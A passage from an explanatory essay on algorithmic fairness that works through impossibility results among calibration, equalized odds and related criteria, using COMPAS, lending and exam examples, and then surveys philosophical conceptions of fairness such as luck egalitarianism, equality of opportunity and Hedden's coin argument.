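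If overall accuracy replaces the predictive value, the remaining room can be calculated exactly. When two groups have the same error rates, their accuracy differs by the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. If the base-rate gap is d and each of the three measures may differ between the groups by up to t, the only tools ruled out are those whose two error rates are more than 2t/d apart. The share of all possible pairs of error rates that remains is 4t/d − 4t²/d², provided that d is at least 2t. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a base-rate gap of 20, 75 percent of the pairs remain.

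Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and an American census survey. For each of 32 pairs of an outcome and a group attribute, such as income and sex, a program looked for a set of people to select. Thirty percent of the people selected had to be errors, and each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. Such a set existed for some selection sizes in 29 of the 32 cases, including 15 where it existed for every size.

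The ratio of the two groups' odds explains some of these results better than the gap in percentage points does. The search failed for the Ukrainian language exam by sex, where the base rates were 4 and 11 percent, but succeeded at every size for income by sex, where they were 36 and 47 percent. The exam data has the smaller gap in percentage points, but its odds differ by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.6 in the income data.

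The program had access to everyone's outcome when it selected people, so its result shows only that a suitable set exists. Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model that has to predict the outcomes could find such a set.

Their test is also lenient about false negatives when a tool selects few people. In the diabetes data, 90 percent of the women and 45 percent of the men had the disease, yet the search succeeded when it selected 5 to 10 percent of the patients. If the false positive rates and predictive values are exactly equal, the identity implies that the tool finds diabetic men about eleven times as often as diabetic women. A tool that selects 5 percent of the patients would find about 11 percent of the diabetic men and 1 percent of the diabetic women. It would still pass, because the false negative rates of 89 and 99 percent are within 20 percent of each other. The sets that the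 program found may have been less unequal, because the false positive rates and predictive values could also differ somewhat. But Bell and colleagues' advice that small selections make fairness easier rests partly on the choice to compare false negative rates.

COMPAS also isn't accurate enough to reach some of the rates that the impossibility results permit. With ProPublica's base rates, a five-point tolerance allows predictive values of 70 percent for Black defendants and 65 percent for white defendants, false negative rates of 45 and 40 percent, and false positive rates of about 25 and 21 percent. At ProPublica's threshold, COMPAS found only 52 percent of the white defendants who were arrested again, with a false positive rate of 23 percent. It would have to rank white defendants more accurately to find 60 percent of those arrested again with a false positive rate of 21 percent.

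Later work measures how far a tool must depart from each criterion. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) examines which decision rules satisfying sufficiency come closest to equalized odds. The distance from equalized odds varies among these rules, so a designer who insists on sufficiency can still reduce the gap in error rates, though the rule with the smallest gap may not be the most accurate.

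### Why accuracy makes room

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why better prediction loosens the conflict. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group, and measure two kinds of violation. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates at the same score. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. For an outcome that either happens or does not, they prove that

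weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × [P(G = a | Y = 1) − P(G = a | Y = 0)]

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and outcome. The weights are larger where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The term in brackets describes the population, so a designer can shrink this budget only by making the score more accurate.

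The calibrated tool described earlier, which gave scores of 0.6 and 0.1 to people in two groups of 1,000, has a mean squared error of 0.165. Group A makes up 71 percent of the people with the outcome and 38 percent of the people without it, a difference of 0.33, so the budget is 0.165 × 0.33, or about 0.054. All of it is imbalance, because the tool is calibrated in both groups. A tool with half the squared error would have half the budget.

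In experiments on COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods that reduced one fairness violation tended to increase another, and that the total violation rose when accuracy fell. But violations in opposite directions cancel in this total, so two tools with the same total can differ in how unfair they are at particular scores or outcomes.

### Weaker criteria and richer outcomes

Designers can also require something weaker than calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a criterion called Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If 25 percent of a group reoffends and every member has a score above 0.25, the tool overstates the group's risk and violates Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, because a group's average calibrated score equals its base rate,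 and an average lies between the lowest and highest values.

Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and in each group a tool flags 60 percent of the people with the outcome and 20 percent of the people without it. Flagged people get a score of 0.7 and everyone else gets 0.1. The error rates are equal, as equalized odds requires, and both base rates lie between 0.1 and 0.7, as Spanning requires. But 75 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome in the first group, and only 43 percent in the second. Spanning therefore offers little to people who want calibration so that a score means the same thing in every group.

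Nielsen and Stewart suggest Spanning as a necessary condition for fairness, not a sufficient one, and argue that it preserves an ideal behind calibration. Only perfect prediction would satisfy Spanning for every possible group, because in a group of one person the score would have to match the outcome. They consider the objection that a company could satisfy Spanning by giving one person in each group a 0 and another a 1. They reply that this could violate equalized odds, since the company doesn't know who will have the outcome. The reply works if equalized odds must hold exactly, but in a group of 1,000, two arbitrary scores typically change the error rates by a fraction of a percentage point, which an auditor would be unlikely to notice.

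The classical proofs also assume that the outcome either happens or does not. Elzayn and Goldin show that calibration and balance can both hold for an outcome with many values. Their example works like this if the outcome is an exam mark from 0 to 100:

- Marks are spread evenly over the whole range. A tool knows only whether each student will get more than 50, and predicts 75 for those students and 25 for the rest.
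- Group A makes up 90 percent of the students above 50 and 10 percent of those below. Within each half, the marks of the two groups are spread in the same way.

Students predicted to get 75 average 75 in both groups, so the predictions are calibrated. Any two students with the same mark had the same prediction, so the predictions are balanced. Yet the groups' average marks are 70 and 30, and the predictions are off by 12.5 marks on average.

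The example relies on an unusual tool, which predicts without error whether a student gets more than 50. The groups differ only in how many of their students do, so this is close to the old exception for perfect prediction. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns when two conditions both hold: group A's share of the people at each outcome never changes direction as the outcome rises, and the average prediction never rises faster than the outcome. The exam tool breaks the second condition, because its prediction jumps from 25 to 75 at a mark of 50.

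Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, study outcomes with several categories. They prove that separation and sufficiency still cannot both hold when base rates differ, provided that the tool gives at least one prediction to some people with each of the possible outcomes. The exam tool has no such prediction, so the two results are consistent.

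Independence and separation, by contrast, can sometimes both hold. Suppose that borrowers repay on time, repay late or default, and that a tool cannot tell late payers from defaulters. If the groups have the same share of borrowers who repay on time and differ only in how the rest divide between late payers and defaulters, the tool can satisfy both criteria and still help predict who will repay on time. Grazioso and colleagues expect such cases to be extremely rare in practice.

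### Disparities that a calibrated score must have

A calibrated score can have equal error rates at one threshold, as the example with two groups of 50 people showed. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves that this cannot happen if two conditions both hold. First, people with higher scores have the outcome more often, and people with the same score have it equally often in both groups. Second, the higher the score, the greater the ratio of its frequency in the group with the higher base rate to its frequency in the other group. This is called the monotone likelihood ratio property. The groups of 50 do not meet the second condition, because the scores of 0.95 all belong to one group and the scores of 0.56 all belong to the other. COMPAS roughly meets both conditions, and Camp cites evidence that the second also holds for models of loan repayment, police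 searches and law school admissions.

Under these conditions, at every threshold that flags some people but not everyone, the group with the higher base rate has more positive predictions, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Camp also proves a minimum size for the gap. If the base rates are p<sub>a</sub> and p<sub>b</sub>, and p<sub>a</sub> is higher, at least one of these holds:

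- The false negative rate in group b is at least p<sub>a</sub> / p<sub>b</sub> times the rate in group a.
- The false positive rate in group a is at least (1 − p<sub>b</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>a</sub>) times the rate in group b.

For base rates of 50 and 45 percent, the minimum ratios are about 1.1 for both error rates. For 50 and 20 percent, they are 2.5 for false negatives and 1.6 for false positives. Camp notes that some auditing software requires such ratios to lie between 0.8 and 1.25, a test that a calibrated tool of this kind must fail in the second case. In the COMPAS case, the minimum ratios are 1.31 for false negatives and 1.24 for false positives, so the bounds force a failure only on false negatives. The actual ratios were much higher, at about 1.7 and 1.9.

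Camp concludes that gaps in error rates have little value as a measure of unfairness, and illustrates this with an imaginary county whose police arrest many more low-risk Black residents for minor offences. Most of these extra defendants have low scores and are not arrested again, so the worse policing improves the measure by lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants. Equal error rates can therefore hide an injustice, but the example does not show that unequal error rates are harmless to the people a tool wrongly flags.

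Some disparities arise without any conflict between fairness criteria. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, points out that if no rule can reduce one group's average loss from errors below a certain level, the two groups' losses can be equal only if the other group's is at least that high too. A model that is too simple to capture a pattern found in only one group will also perform worse for that group, however much data it has. Than argues further that small groups are harder to learn about from limited data even when a perfect rule exists. The formal bound for this case is weaker than the argument, since it shows only that the ratio of the groups' losses can average at least 1/4, where 1 would mean equality.

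### Can a checklist certify fairness?

The Pokémon theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola holds that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness as long as the two groups' data differ. This is a different kind of limit, because it applies even when base rates are equal and every criterion on the list is satisfied. The name comes from the Pokémon slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

The proof is geometric. Each group's data is a point in a space, with different data always giving different points, and an arrow runs from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion corresponds to a direction in the space, and a tool satisfies the criterion if the arrow is at right angles to that direction. In ordinary space, an arrow that points straight up passes both a north–south test and an east–west test. The space in the proof has infinitely many dimensions, so a finite list of criteria always leaves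 some directions unchecked. Even if the arrow passes every test on the list, its length is not zero, because the groups' data differ. The arrow's own direction then gives a new criterion, which the tool fails. Adding that criterion to the list doesn't help, because the same argument applies to any tool that satisfies the longer list while the groups' data still differ.

A criterion can miss a difference between two groups. Suppose everyone in one group has two previous convictions, while half of the other group have none and half have four. A criterion that compares the average number of convictions misses this difference, because both averages are 2. One that compares the average of the squares detects it, because those averages are 4 and 8.

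The theorem supports the modest conclusion that passing an audit does not prove two groups are alike in every respect. It is less convincing as evidence that a tool is unfair, because the proof's criterion compares the groups' data, not the tool's decisions. If one group lives slightly farther from the courthouse, some criterion will detect that, even if the tool ignores addresses or gives everyone the same score. Whether the difference matters is a moral question that geometry cannot settle.

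The theorem is also less restrictive when there is less to compare. COMPAS scores take only ten values, so comparing the groups at nine thresholds shows whether their scores have the same distribution. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria. They also show that the largest possible remaining difference shrinks as one adds well-chosen criteria. In the COMPAS data, it became too small to measure after two criteria.

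They present the theorem as the reason the debate about fairness has lasted sixty years. That explanation does not fit the dispute over COMPAS well, because ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which of two known criteria mattered and had not overlooked another one.

### When a designer faces a hard choice

The difficulty of the choice depends partly on which criteria the designer wants to combine. For demographic parity and equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola prove a minimum for the combined departure from the two criteria. The gap in the rate of positive predictions plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates in either group. With ProPublica's figures, this minimum is about 3.5 percentage points, and the actual sum for COMPAS was about 46. The minimum therefore explains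 very little of COMPAS's failure to meet these two criteria.

Predictive parity is harder to combine with equalized odds in this case. With a higher threshold for Black defendants, COMPAS could flag roughly 50 percent of the people in each group who are arrested again and 25 percent of those who are not. About 68 percent of the flagged Black defendants and 56 percent of the flagged white defendants would then be arrested again.

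The choice matters less when the odds of the outcome are similar in both groups, or when the tool makes few errors. How much it matters also depends on what happens to the people flagged. With base rates of 50 and 45 percent, the disparity at the start of this section amounts to 36 extra false positives for every 1,000 people without the outcome. A school can probably accept that if a flag leads to an offer of free tutoring, but those 36 people have a serious complaint if it leads to a night in jail.

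Choosing between fairness criteria is hard when groups have very different odds of the predicted outcome, predictions are poor and mistakes do serious harm. A designer should then look first for a more accurate tool, since accuracy reduces total unfairness without favouring one criterion over another. Courts whose tool ranks defendants only moderately well, as COMPAS does, must decide which inequality between groups they are willing to defend.

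## What ideas of fairness lie behind the criteria?

A moral argument for one criterion over another needs a conception of fairness. This is a moral view of what fairness requires, distinct from any statistical condition meant to express it. The most familiar conception, that fairness means treating like cases alike, goes back to Aristotle. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could accept this view.

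### Treating like cases alike

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the maxim "treat like cases alike" supports either side, depending on which likeness matters. It favours sufficiency and predictive parity if defendants count as alike when they have the same score, and equalized odds if they count as alike when they go on to do the same thing, such as staying out of trouble for two years.

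The maxim leaves open who decides what counts as alike. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of an employer looking for workers who will accept low pay. That employer treats like cases alike by giving the same answer to everyone with the same wage demands. The applicants may think that equal skill or equal need makes them alike.

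Applied strictly to individuals, the maxim also rules out sharp thresholds. If a bank lends to everyone with a score of at least 0.70, two applicants with scores of 0.699 and 0.701 are nearly identical but get opposite answers. Only a partly random rule, in which the chance of a loan rises gradually with the score, avoids this. Fairness also sometimes seems to require treating unlike cases alike. For example, airports screen everybody's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to carry a weapon.

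### Comparative and non-comparative complaints

The philosopher Joel Feinberg observed in 1974 that what a person is due only sometimes depends on how others fare. If a teacher gives two students different marks for identical essays, the student with the lower mark has a comparative complaint. If the teacher marks a student's correct answer wrong, the student has a non-comparative complaint, even if the teacher made the same mistake with the whole class.

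All four fairness criteria compare groups, so they capture only complaints that one group is treated worse than another. COMPAS could equalize its false positive rates by wrongly flagging about 320 more of the white defendants in ProPublica's data. Neither group could then complain of a higher rate, but the 805 Black defendants whom the tool wrongly flagged would be no better off, and each could still object to the mistake itself.

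The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several non-comparative complaints about algorithms: that they are inaccurate, that they judge individuals by the groups they belong to, that they replace human judgement, and that nobody can explain their results. Some scholars would call these matters of justice and keep the word "fairness" for comparisons. American constitutional law similarly separates equal protection from due process.

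### Several egalitarian ideas under one name

Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, argues that "fairness" in this field is best understood as a placeholder for several egalitarian views. These share the premise that people are in some basic sense equals but differ on what follows from it. Binns first considers two other explanations of what is wrong with a discriminatory algorithm. The first is that discrimination is wrong because it involves contempt or prejudice, but software has neither, although its designers may. The second is that it is wrong to judge individuals by generalizations. That would rule out nearly every selection method, since even a good aptitude test relies on a generalization from test scores to performance at work.

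Egalitarians also disagree about whether people should be equal in welfare, resources, what they are able to do, or their standing as citizens. The fairness criteria instead equalize predictions or errors. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes this a general objection, because the same decision can affect people very differently. For example, being refused a loan may inconvenience one applicant but cause another to lose her home.

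#### Luck egalitarianism

Luck egalitarians think it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck, but not through their own free choices. By bad luck they mean brute luck, such as the family someone is born into, rather than the result of a gamble that person could have declined. Binns applies the idea to COMPAS, objecting to the use of facts such as crime in a defendant's family or neighbourhood, which defendants mostly do not choose. The objection may not apply to COMPAS itself, since equivant says only six inputs enter the risk assessment, but it applies to any score that uses such facts.

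*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) matches luck egalitarianism with demographic parity. Nobody chooses their race or sex, so a luck egalitarian will not want a person's prospects to depend on them. But demographic parity can work against people with bad luck. Suppose an agency offers training to jobseekers who it predicts will still be unemployed in six months. Because employers discriminate, 400 of 1,000 women will still be out of work then, compared with 200 of 1,000 men. A tool that predicted this perfectly would give 400 of the 600 training places to women. Demographic parity would give each group 300, so at least 100 women who need training would miss out, and at least 100 men who don't need it would get it.

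Demographic parity also ignores differences in luck within a group, such as between a white defendant who grew up in poverty and one who did not. A disadvantage can be unfair even when it results from a choice. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that luck egalitarianism abandons people who choose to care for dependants instead of earning a wage. Binns adds the case of someone who stays in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it.

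#### Equality of opportunity

*Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes three versions of equality of opportunity. On the narrow view, a decision-maker should treat people alike if they are similarly qualified now. On the broad view, which John Rawls developed, society should give people of equal ability and ambition equal prospects from childhood onward, whatever their family background. On the middle view, decision-makers should discount differences in qualifications that past injustice caused. A university might therefore judge an applicant's grades against the quality of her school. The economist John Roemer describes the disagreement as one about when the competition for good positions starts.

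Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, show what one must assume to get from this ideal to a criterion. They define a person's advantage as the benefit she actually gets minus the benefit she deserves. Equality of opportunity then requires that among people who deserve the same, advantage has the same distribution in every group. Different assumptions about desert turn this one requirement into different criteria:

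- If everyone deserves the same and the prediction Ŷ is the benefit, Ŷ must have the same distribution in each group. This is demographic parity.
- If the actual outcome Y shows what a person deserves and Ŷ is the benefit, Ŷ must have the same distribution in each group among people with the same Y. This is equalized odds.
- If Ŷ shows what a person deserves and Y is the benefit, Y must have the same distribution in each group among people with the same Ŷ. This gives predictive parity, along with the matching condition for negative predictions.

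This defense of equalized odds for COMPAS works only if everyone with a new arrest is equally accountable for it, which is doubtful if policing is uneven. The argument for predictive parity is stranger, because it requires counting a defendant's own later conduct as a benefit that the tool gives him.

Heidari and colleagues class the first two as Rawlsian and the third as luck egalitarian. They illustrate the difference with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If people are accountable for their education, the Rawlsian version gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. The luck egalitarian version compares people with others of their own sex, since women may have had less access to education. It gives Alice and Ben the same prospects because she has the most education among the women and he has the most among the men.

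Scholars disagree about these pairings. Kuppler and colleagues link demographic parity to luck egalitarianism, Heidari and colleagues link it to Rawlsian equality of opportunity, and *Relative notions of fairness* more tentatively links it to the broad view. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) matches Rawls's principle with both demographic parity and equalized odds. When base rates differ, only decisions unrelated to the outcome can meet both criteria, so a designer cannot choose between them using the principle alone. Rawls was also writing about how a society develops children's talents, whereas banks and courts make decisions about people long after that.

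*Relative notions of fairness* links equalized odds to the middle view by a less direct argument. Wrongful refusals and detentions also burden families and neighbourhoods, so a group that suffers more of them may fall further behind. Unequal error rates are therefore a sign that a system may perpetuate disadvantage, but they do not show which remedy would help.

*Fairness and Machine Fairness*, by Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, gives a counterexample in which equalized odds does not guarantee fairness even on the narrow view. A graduate school requires a test that is held only on a minority's religious holiday. Few members of the minority take it, but the test is perfectly accurate for those who do. The error rates are zero for both groups, yet most of the minority could not apply. The paper also gives an example of a fair hiring test that violates equalized odds, but it is less convincing.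 It relies on a minority having more qualified applicants and therefore more true positives, but a higher base rate does not by itself change the share of qualified applicants who pass.

#### Priority to the worst off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose one policy leaves two people with 1 and 10 units of some good, and another leaves them with 1 each. A strict egalitarian prefers the second policy because its outcome is equal. The levelling-down objection to this view is that the second policy makes one person worse off and nobody better off. A prioritarian prefers the first. Rawls's difference principle also departs from strict equality, since it permits inequalities that most improve the position of the worst-off group.

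None of the four criteria gives priority to the worst off, because each requires equality. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) explains how to construct a criterion that does. It separates the question of who has equal claims from the question of how benefits should be distributed. One can still hold that people without a new arrest have equal claims, but replace equality with maximin, the rule of making the worst-off group as well off as possible. If one tool has false positive rates of 45 percent in both groups and another has rates of 40 and 15 percent, only the first satisfies equality, but the second is better under maximin because even its worse-off group has a rate below 45 percent.

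Even this revised criterion compares group averages, whereas prioritarians care about individuals. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that theories of distributive justice typically concern individuals, which makes them hard to apply to injustice between groups.

### Two views of the data

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces many disagreements to beliefs about data. It distinguishes the qualities that a decision would ideally be based on, such as an applicant's ability, from the measurements used in their place, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so a designer has to assume something about them.

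On the worldview that Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", the measurements are roughly accurate. People with similar scores then have similar abilities, so a rule that treats similar scores alike also treats similar people alike. On the worldview they call "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of ability, and any large gap in their scores comes from the measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that the verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students. If a gap in scores is only a distortion, admitting the same share of each group corrects it, which is a case for demographic parity.

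Each policy can go wrong if its worldview is false. If the groups differ in the relevant ability, equal admission rates turn away some members of one group in favour of less able members of the other. If the scores misrepresent ability, decisions based on them will be distorted too. Both worldviews can also be partly wrong, as when a test exaggerates a real difference between the groups.

"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups may differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. Friedler and colleagues put both readings under one axiom because the mathematics is the same. However, evidence about a test could count against the belief that groups have equal ability but could not refute the view that a college should disregard the effects of bad schools.

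The contrast between the worldviews explains disputes about demographic parity better than it explains the COMPAS dispute. In that dispute, equalized odds and predictive parity both treat recorded arrests as the outcome, so someone who distrusts arrest records has reason to doubt both criteria.

### When the complaint is about justice

*Fairness* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that the right response to algorithmic bias depends on whether one sees it as a problem of fairness or as some other problem of justice. Vredenburgh regards calibration as a compelling measure of fairness because it makes a given prediction equally good evidence for people in every group. But a calibrated system may become more accurate by using social patterns that reinforce unjust disadvantage. Where institutions are unjust, Vredenburgh would put other values of justice ahead of fairness. The paper's recommendations include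 modelling structural injustice explicitly and replacing some thresholds with weighted lotteries.

The argument depends on the claim that fairness has no value without just background institutions. Vogt (2024), in *AI and Fairness*, quotes a milder version from the chapter: "without just institutions, fairness is of little moral worth". The milder version is easier to defend because, even in a deeply unjust country, a defendant has a complaint if a judge jails him and releases another defendant whose case is identical, though the country's injustices may matter more.

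Narayanan (2026) goes further in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, arguing that the debate over whether algorithms can be fair is misdirected. Narayanan wants researchers to study the organizations and politics around a system, because they can learn little from its statistical properties about what happens to people.

### A lender in an unequal society

To test these conceptions, suppose that a bank uses a model that accurately estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and that past injustice has left group B poorer than group A. Each group has 1,000 applicants. The bank approves applicants with a 95 percent chance of repaying and refuses those with a 60 percent chance.

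| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 95 percent chance, all approved | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants with a 60 percent chance, all refused | 200 | 600 |
| Share of applicants approved | 80% | 40% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 95% |
| Share refused among those who would repay | 14% | 49% |
| Share approved among those who would default | 33% | 8% |

The model is calibrated and meets predictive parity, but fails demographic parity and equalized odds. Someone who thinks applicants with the same score are alike will find nothing unfair, since the bank gives them the same answer. Someone who compares applicants who would repay will object that the bank refuses nearly half of those in group B. All 480 refused applicants who would have repaid, including 120 in group A, may have a non-comparative complaint if the bank could easily have learned more about them.

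Luck egalitarians and supporters of the middle view will object that the bank counts undeserved poverty against people. Hellman, a legal philosopher, argues that doing this compounds the earlier injustice, so the bank has a moral reason to act differently, though other reasons can outweigh it. On the broad view of equality of opportunity, the government is responsible for the remedy and taxpayers should pay for it.

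Demographic parity would be a crude remedy. The bank could meet it by approving another 400 people in group B, of whom about 240 would repay and 160 would default. A prioritarian would weigh the good the loans do for the 240 against the harm default does to the 160, giving extra weight to whoever is poorest. The bank could also meet demographic parity by refusing 400 applicants it now approves in group A, which would help nobody in group B. Neither policy would help the 200 low-scoring applicants in group A, some of whom may also have been born poor.

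Better data would not resolve the disagreement, because the example assumes that the data are accurate. Only the moral reading of "we're all equal" still applies, on which the bank should treat the groups as if injustice had not made them different. *Relative notions of fairness* warns that, taken to its logical conclusion, such a policy could require the bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it. Under Vredenburgh's distinction, the bank's model could instead be fair but its effect unjust. A weighted lottery would then give some chance of a loan to applicants who are 60 percent likely to repay, at some cost to the bank.

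### One sound conception or several?

Pluralists hold that more than one conception of fairness is sound and that none reduces to the others. The lending case supports this view, because each complaint seems to have some force and no single conception accounts for all of them. The applicant in group B who would have repaid and the poor applicant in group A each have a grievance that the other may lack. Choosing one policy does not make the remaining complaints baseless.

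*Relative notions of fairness* reviews six explanations of why discrimination is wrong and finds none complete. For instance, the idea that people should not suffer for traits they cannot control does not explain why religious discrimination is wrong, since people can change their religion. Explanations based on prejudice or disrespect fit this case better.

Castro and colleagues are pluralists about fairness measures because none of the measures they examine always tracks an egalitarian ideal. That supports using several measures, but it does not show that several ideals are sound, since a single correct ideal might also require different measures in different cases. Kuppler and colleagues observe that political philosophers have not agreed on one theory of distributive justice and probably never will. This is also weak evidence that several ideals are sound, because people can disagree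 indefinitely about a question that has one right answer.

The main objection to pluralism is that it lists conceptions of fairness without a theory to explain why they belong on the list and what to do when they conflict. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) argues that it is not enough to group some cases together, label them fair and proceed. Without a theory, the bank could defend its current policy by citing whichever conception supports it.

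*A Justice-Based Framework* distinguishes equal claims from patterns of benefit, which helps to organise the list. For example, a defender of the bank's model and a luck egalitarian may both want equality and disagree only about which applicants have equal claims. The distinction does not settle which of them is right. Pluralists can reply that no formula could settle it, and that weighing complaints takes judgement. They would still have to explain to refused applicants why the bank's losses outweighed their claims.

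## Is one criterion the correct test of fairness?

The impossibility results create a moral dilemma only if fairness requires at least two criteria that cannot hold together. If fairness requires calibration but not equal error rates, unequal error rates are a side effect of fair prediction, and nobody has to weigh one kind of unfairness against another. Much of the philosophical debate about this possibility responds to *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), which argues for it with an example about coins.

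### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden asks whether a predictive algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their group membership. He sets aside unfairness to whole groups and separates predictions from the decisions people make with them.

In his example, each person gets a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each has a label that gives its exact chance of landing heads. A random draw then sends each person to room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict who is a "heads person", meaning someone whose coin will land heads. It reads the label, uses that number as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The argument runs as follows:

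1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every fair predictive algorithm meets it.
2. The coin-reading algorithm is perfectly fair.
3. The coin-reading algorithm can violate every criterion on a list of eleven except calibration within groups.
4. Therefore, none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

The ten criteria include demographic parity, predictive parity, the two halves of equalized odds and the two balance conditions from Kleinberg and colleagues. To show that all ten can fail at once, Hedden puts 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125 in room A, and 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4 in room B. The figures in the table are for coins that land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

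| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
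| Share predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The base rates are equal, so they cannot explain the disparities. The coins in Room A have chances of heads further from 0.5, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. Calibration holds because a coin labelled 0.75 has the same chance of landing heads in either room.

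Predictive parity and equalized odds both fail in this example, so it doesn't support Northpointe's claim that COMPAS was fair because its flags were right about equally often for Black and white defendants. The only defence it leaves open is the one that compares defendants who received the same score.

Hedden thinks the algorithm is obviously fair. It ignores the rooms, it uses the one fact that matters, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better. He answers the objection that nothing is at stake by saying that one could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions without making them unfair to anyone because of their room. He also offers a version without coins, in which people scored by any perfectly calibrated algorithm for predicting crime or loan default are assigned to rooms at random. Injustice may have shaped their lives, he argues, but the algorithm still isn't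 unfair to them because of their room.

This argument rules out other criteria but does not prove that calibration is necessary. Hedden argues separately that without calibration, the same score would be stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He also notes that calibration can conflict with the demand that an algorithm ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of landing heads and each coin in room B a 30 percent chance. The algorithm can then be calibrated within each room only if it takes people's rooms into account. If he had to choose, Hedden would keep calibration and drop the demand.

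### Long on false positive rates

Long (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness* by asking who could complain. He imagines a teacher who gives every paper an A or a B. In section 1 of the course, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80 percent of the Bs in each section are correct. If an undeserved B counts as a false positive, the false positive rate is 10 percent in section 1 (2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A) and 40 percent in section 2 (4 of 10).

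Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He can complain about the mistake, but Long denies that he can complain of unfairness to section 2. His argument has three premises:

- A higher false positive rate in one group gives its members no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
- If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair.
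- If nobody can complain in this way, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long argues that Filbert has no reason to wish he were in section 1, because the teacher uses the same grading procedure in both sections and a B has a 20 percent chance of being wrong in either. But this risk can be higher in the section with the lower false positive rate. If the teacher graded section 1 more harshly and gave it 12 Bs, 3 of them undeserved, a B there would have a 25 percent chance of being wrong. Filbert should then prefer section 2, even though its false positive rate is 40 percent and section 1's would be only 15 percent.

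The example doesn't fully isolate calibration, because the grades are equally reliable only for Bs. In section 1, 18 of the 20 As are deserved, but in section 2 only 6 of the 10 are. The grades therefore satisfy predictive parity but not sufficiency. If Filbert has no reason to switch sections, it is because the teacher would have given his paper the same grade in either one.

Long also argues that fairness does not always give a reason to equalize false positive rates. When a calibrated score has a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate, equalizing the rates means using a higher threshold for that group or a lower one for the other. Suppose a government used COMPAS to choose high-risk defendants for a cash grant. Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same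 risk got the money. Long finds it implausible that fairness gives any reason to do this. A defender of equal error rates could reply that the criterion applies only to mistakes that harm people, but would then have to give up the claim that it applies to every prediction.

He also tries to explain why equal false positive rates seem fair. Suppose the organizers of a caving trip know which 150 people are short enough to go, but have room for only 120. A fair lottery would give each of the 150 people a 20 percent chance of missing out, whether they were men or women. But if the organizers can only estimate people's heights from their stride length, they don't know who is short enough, so they can't hold this lottery.

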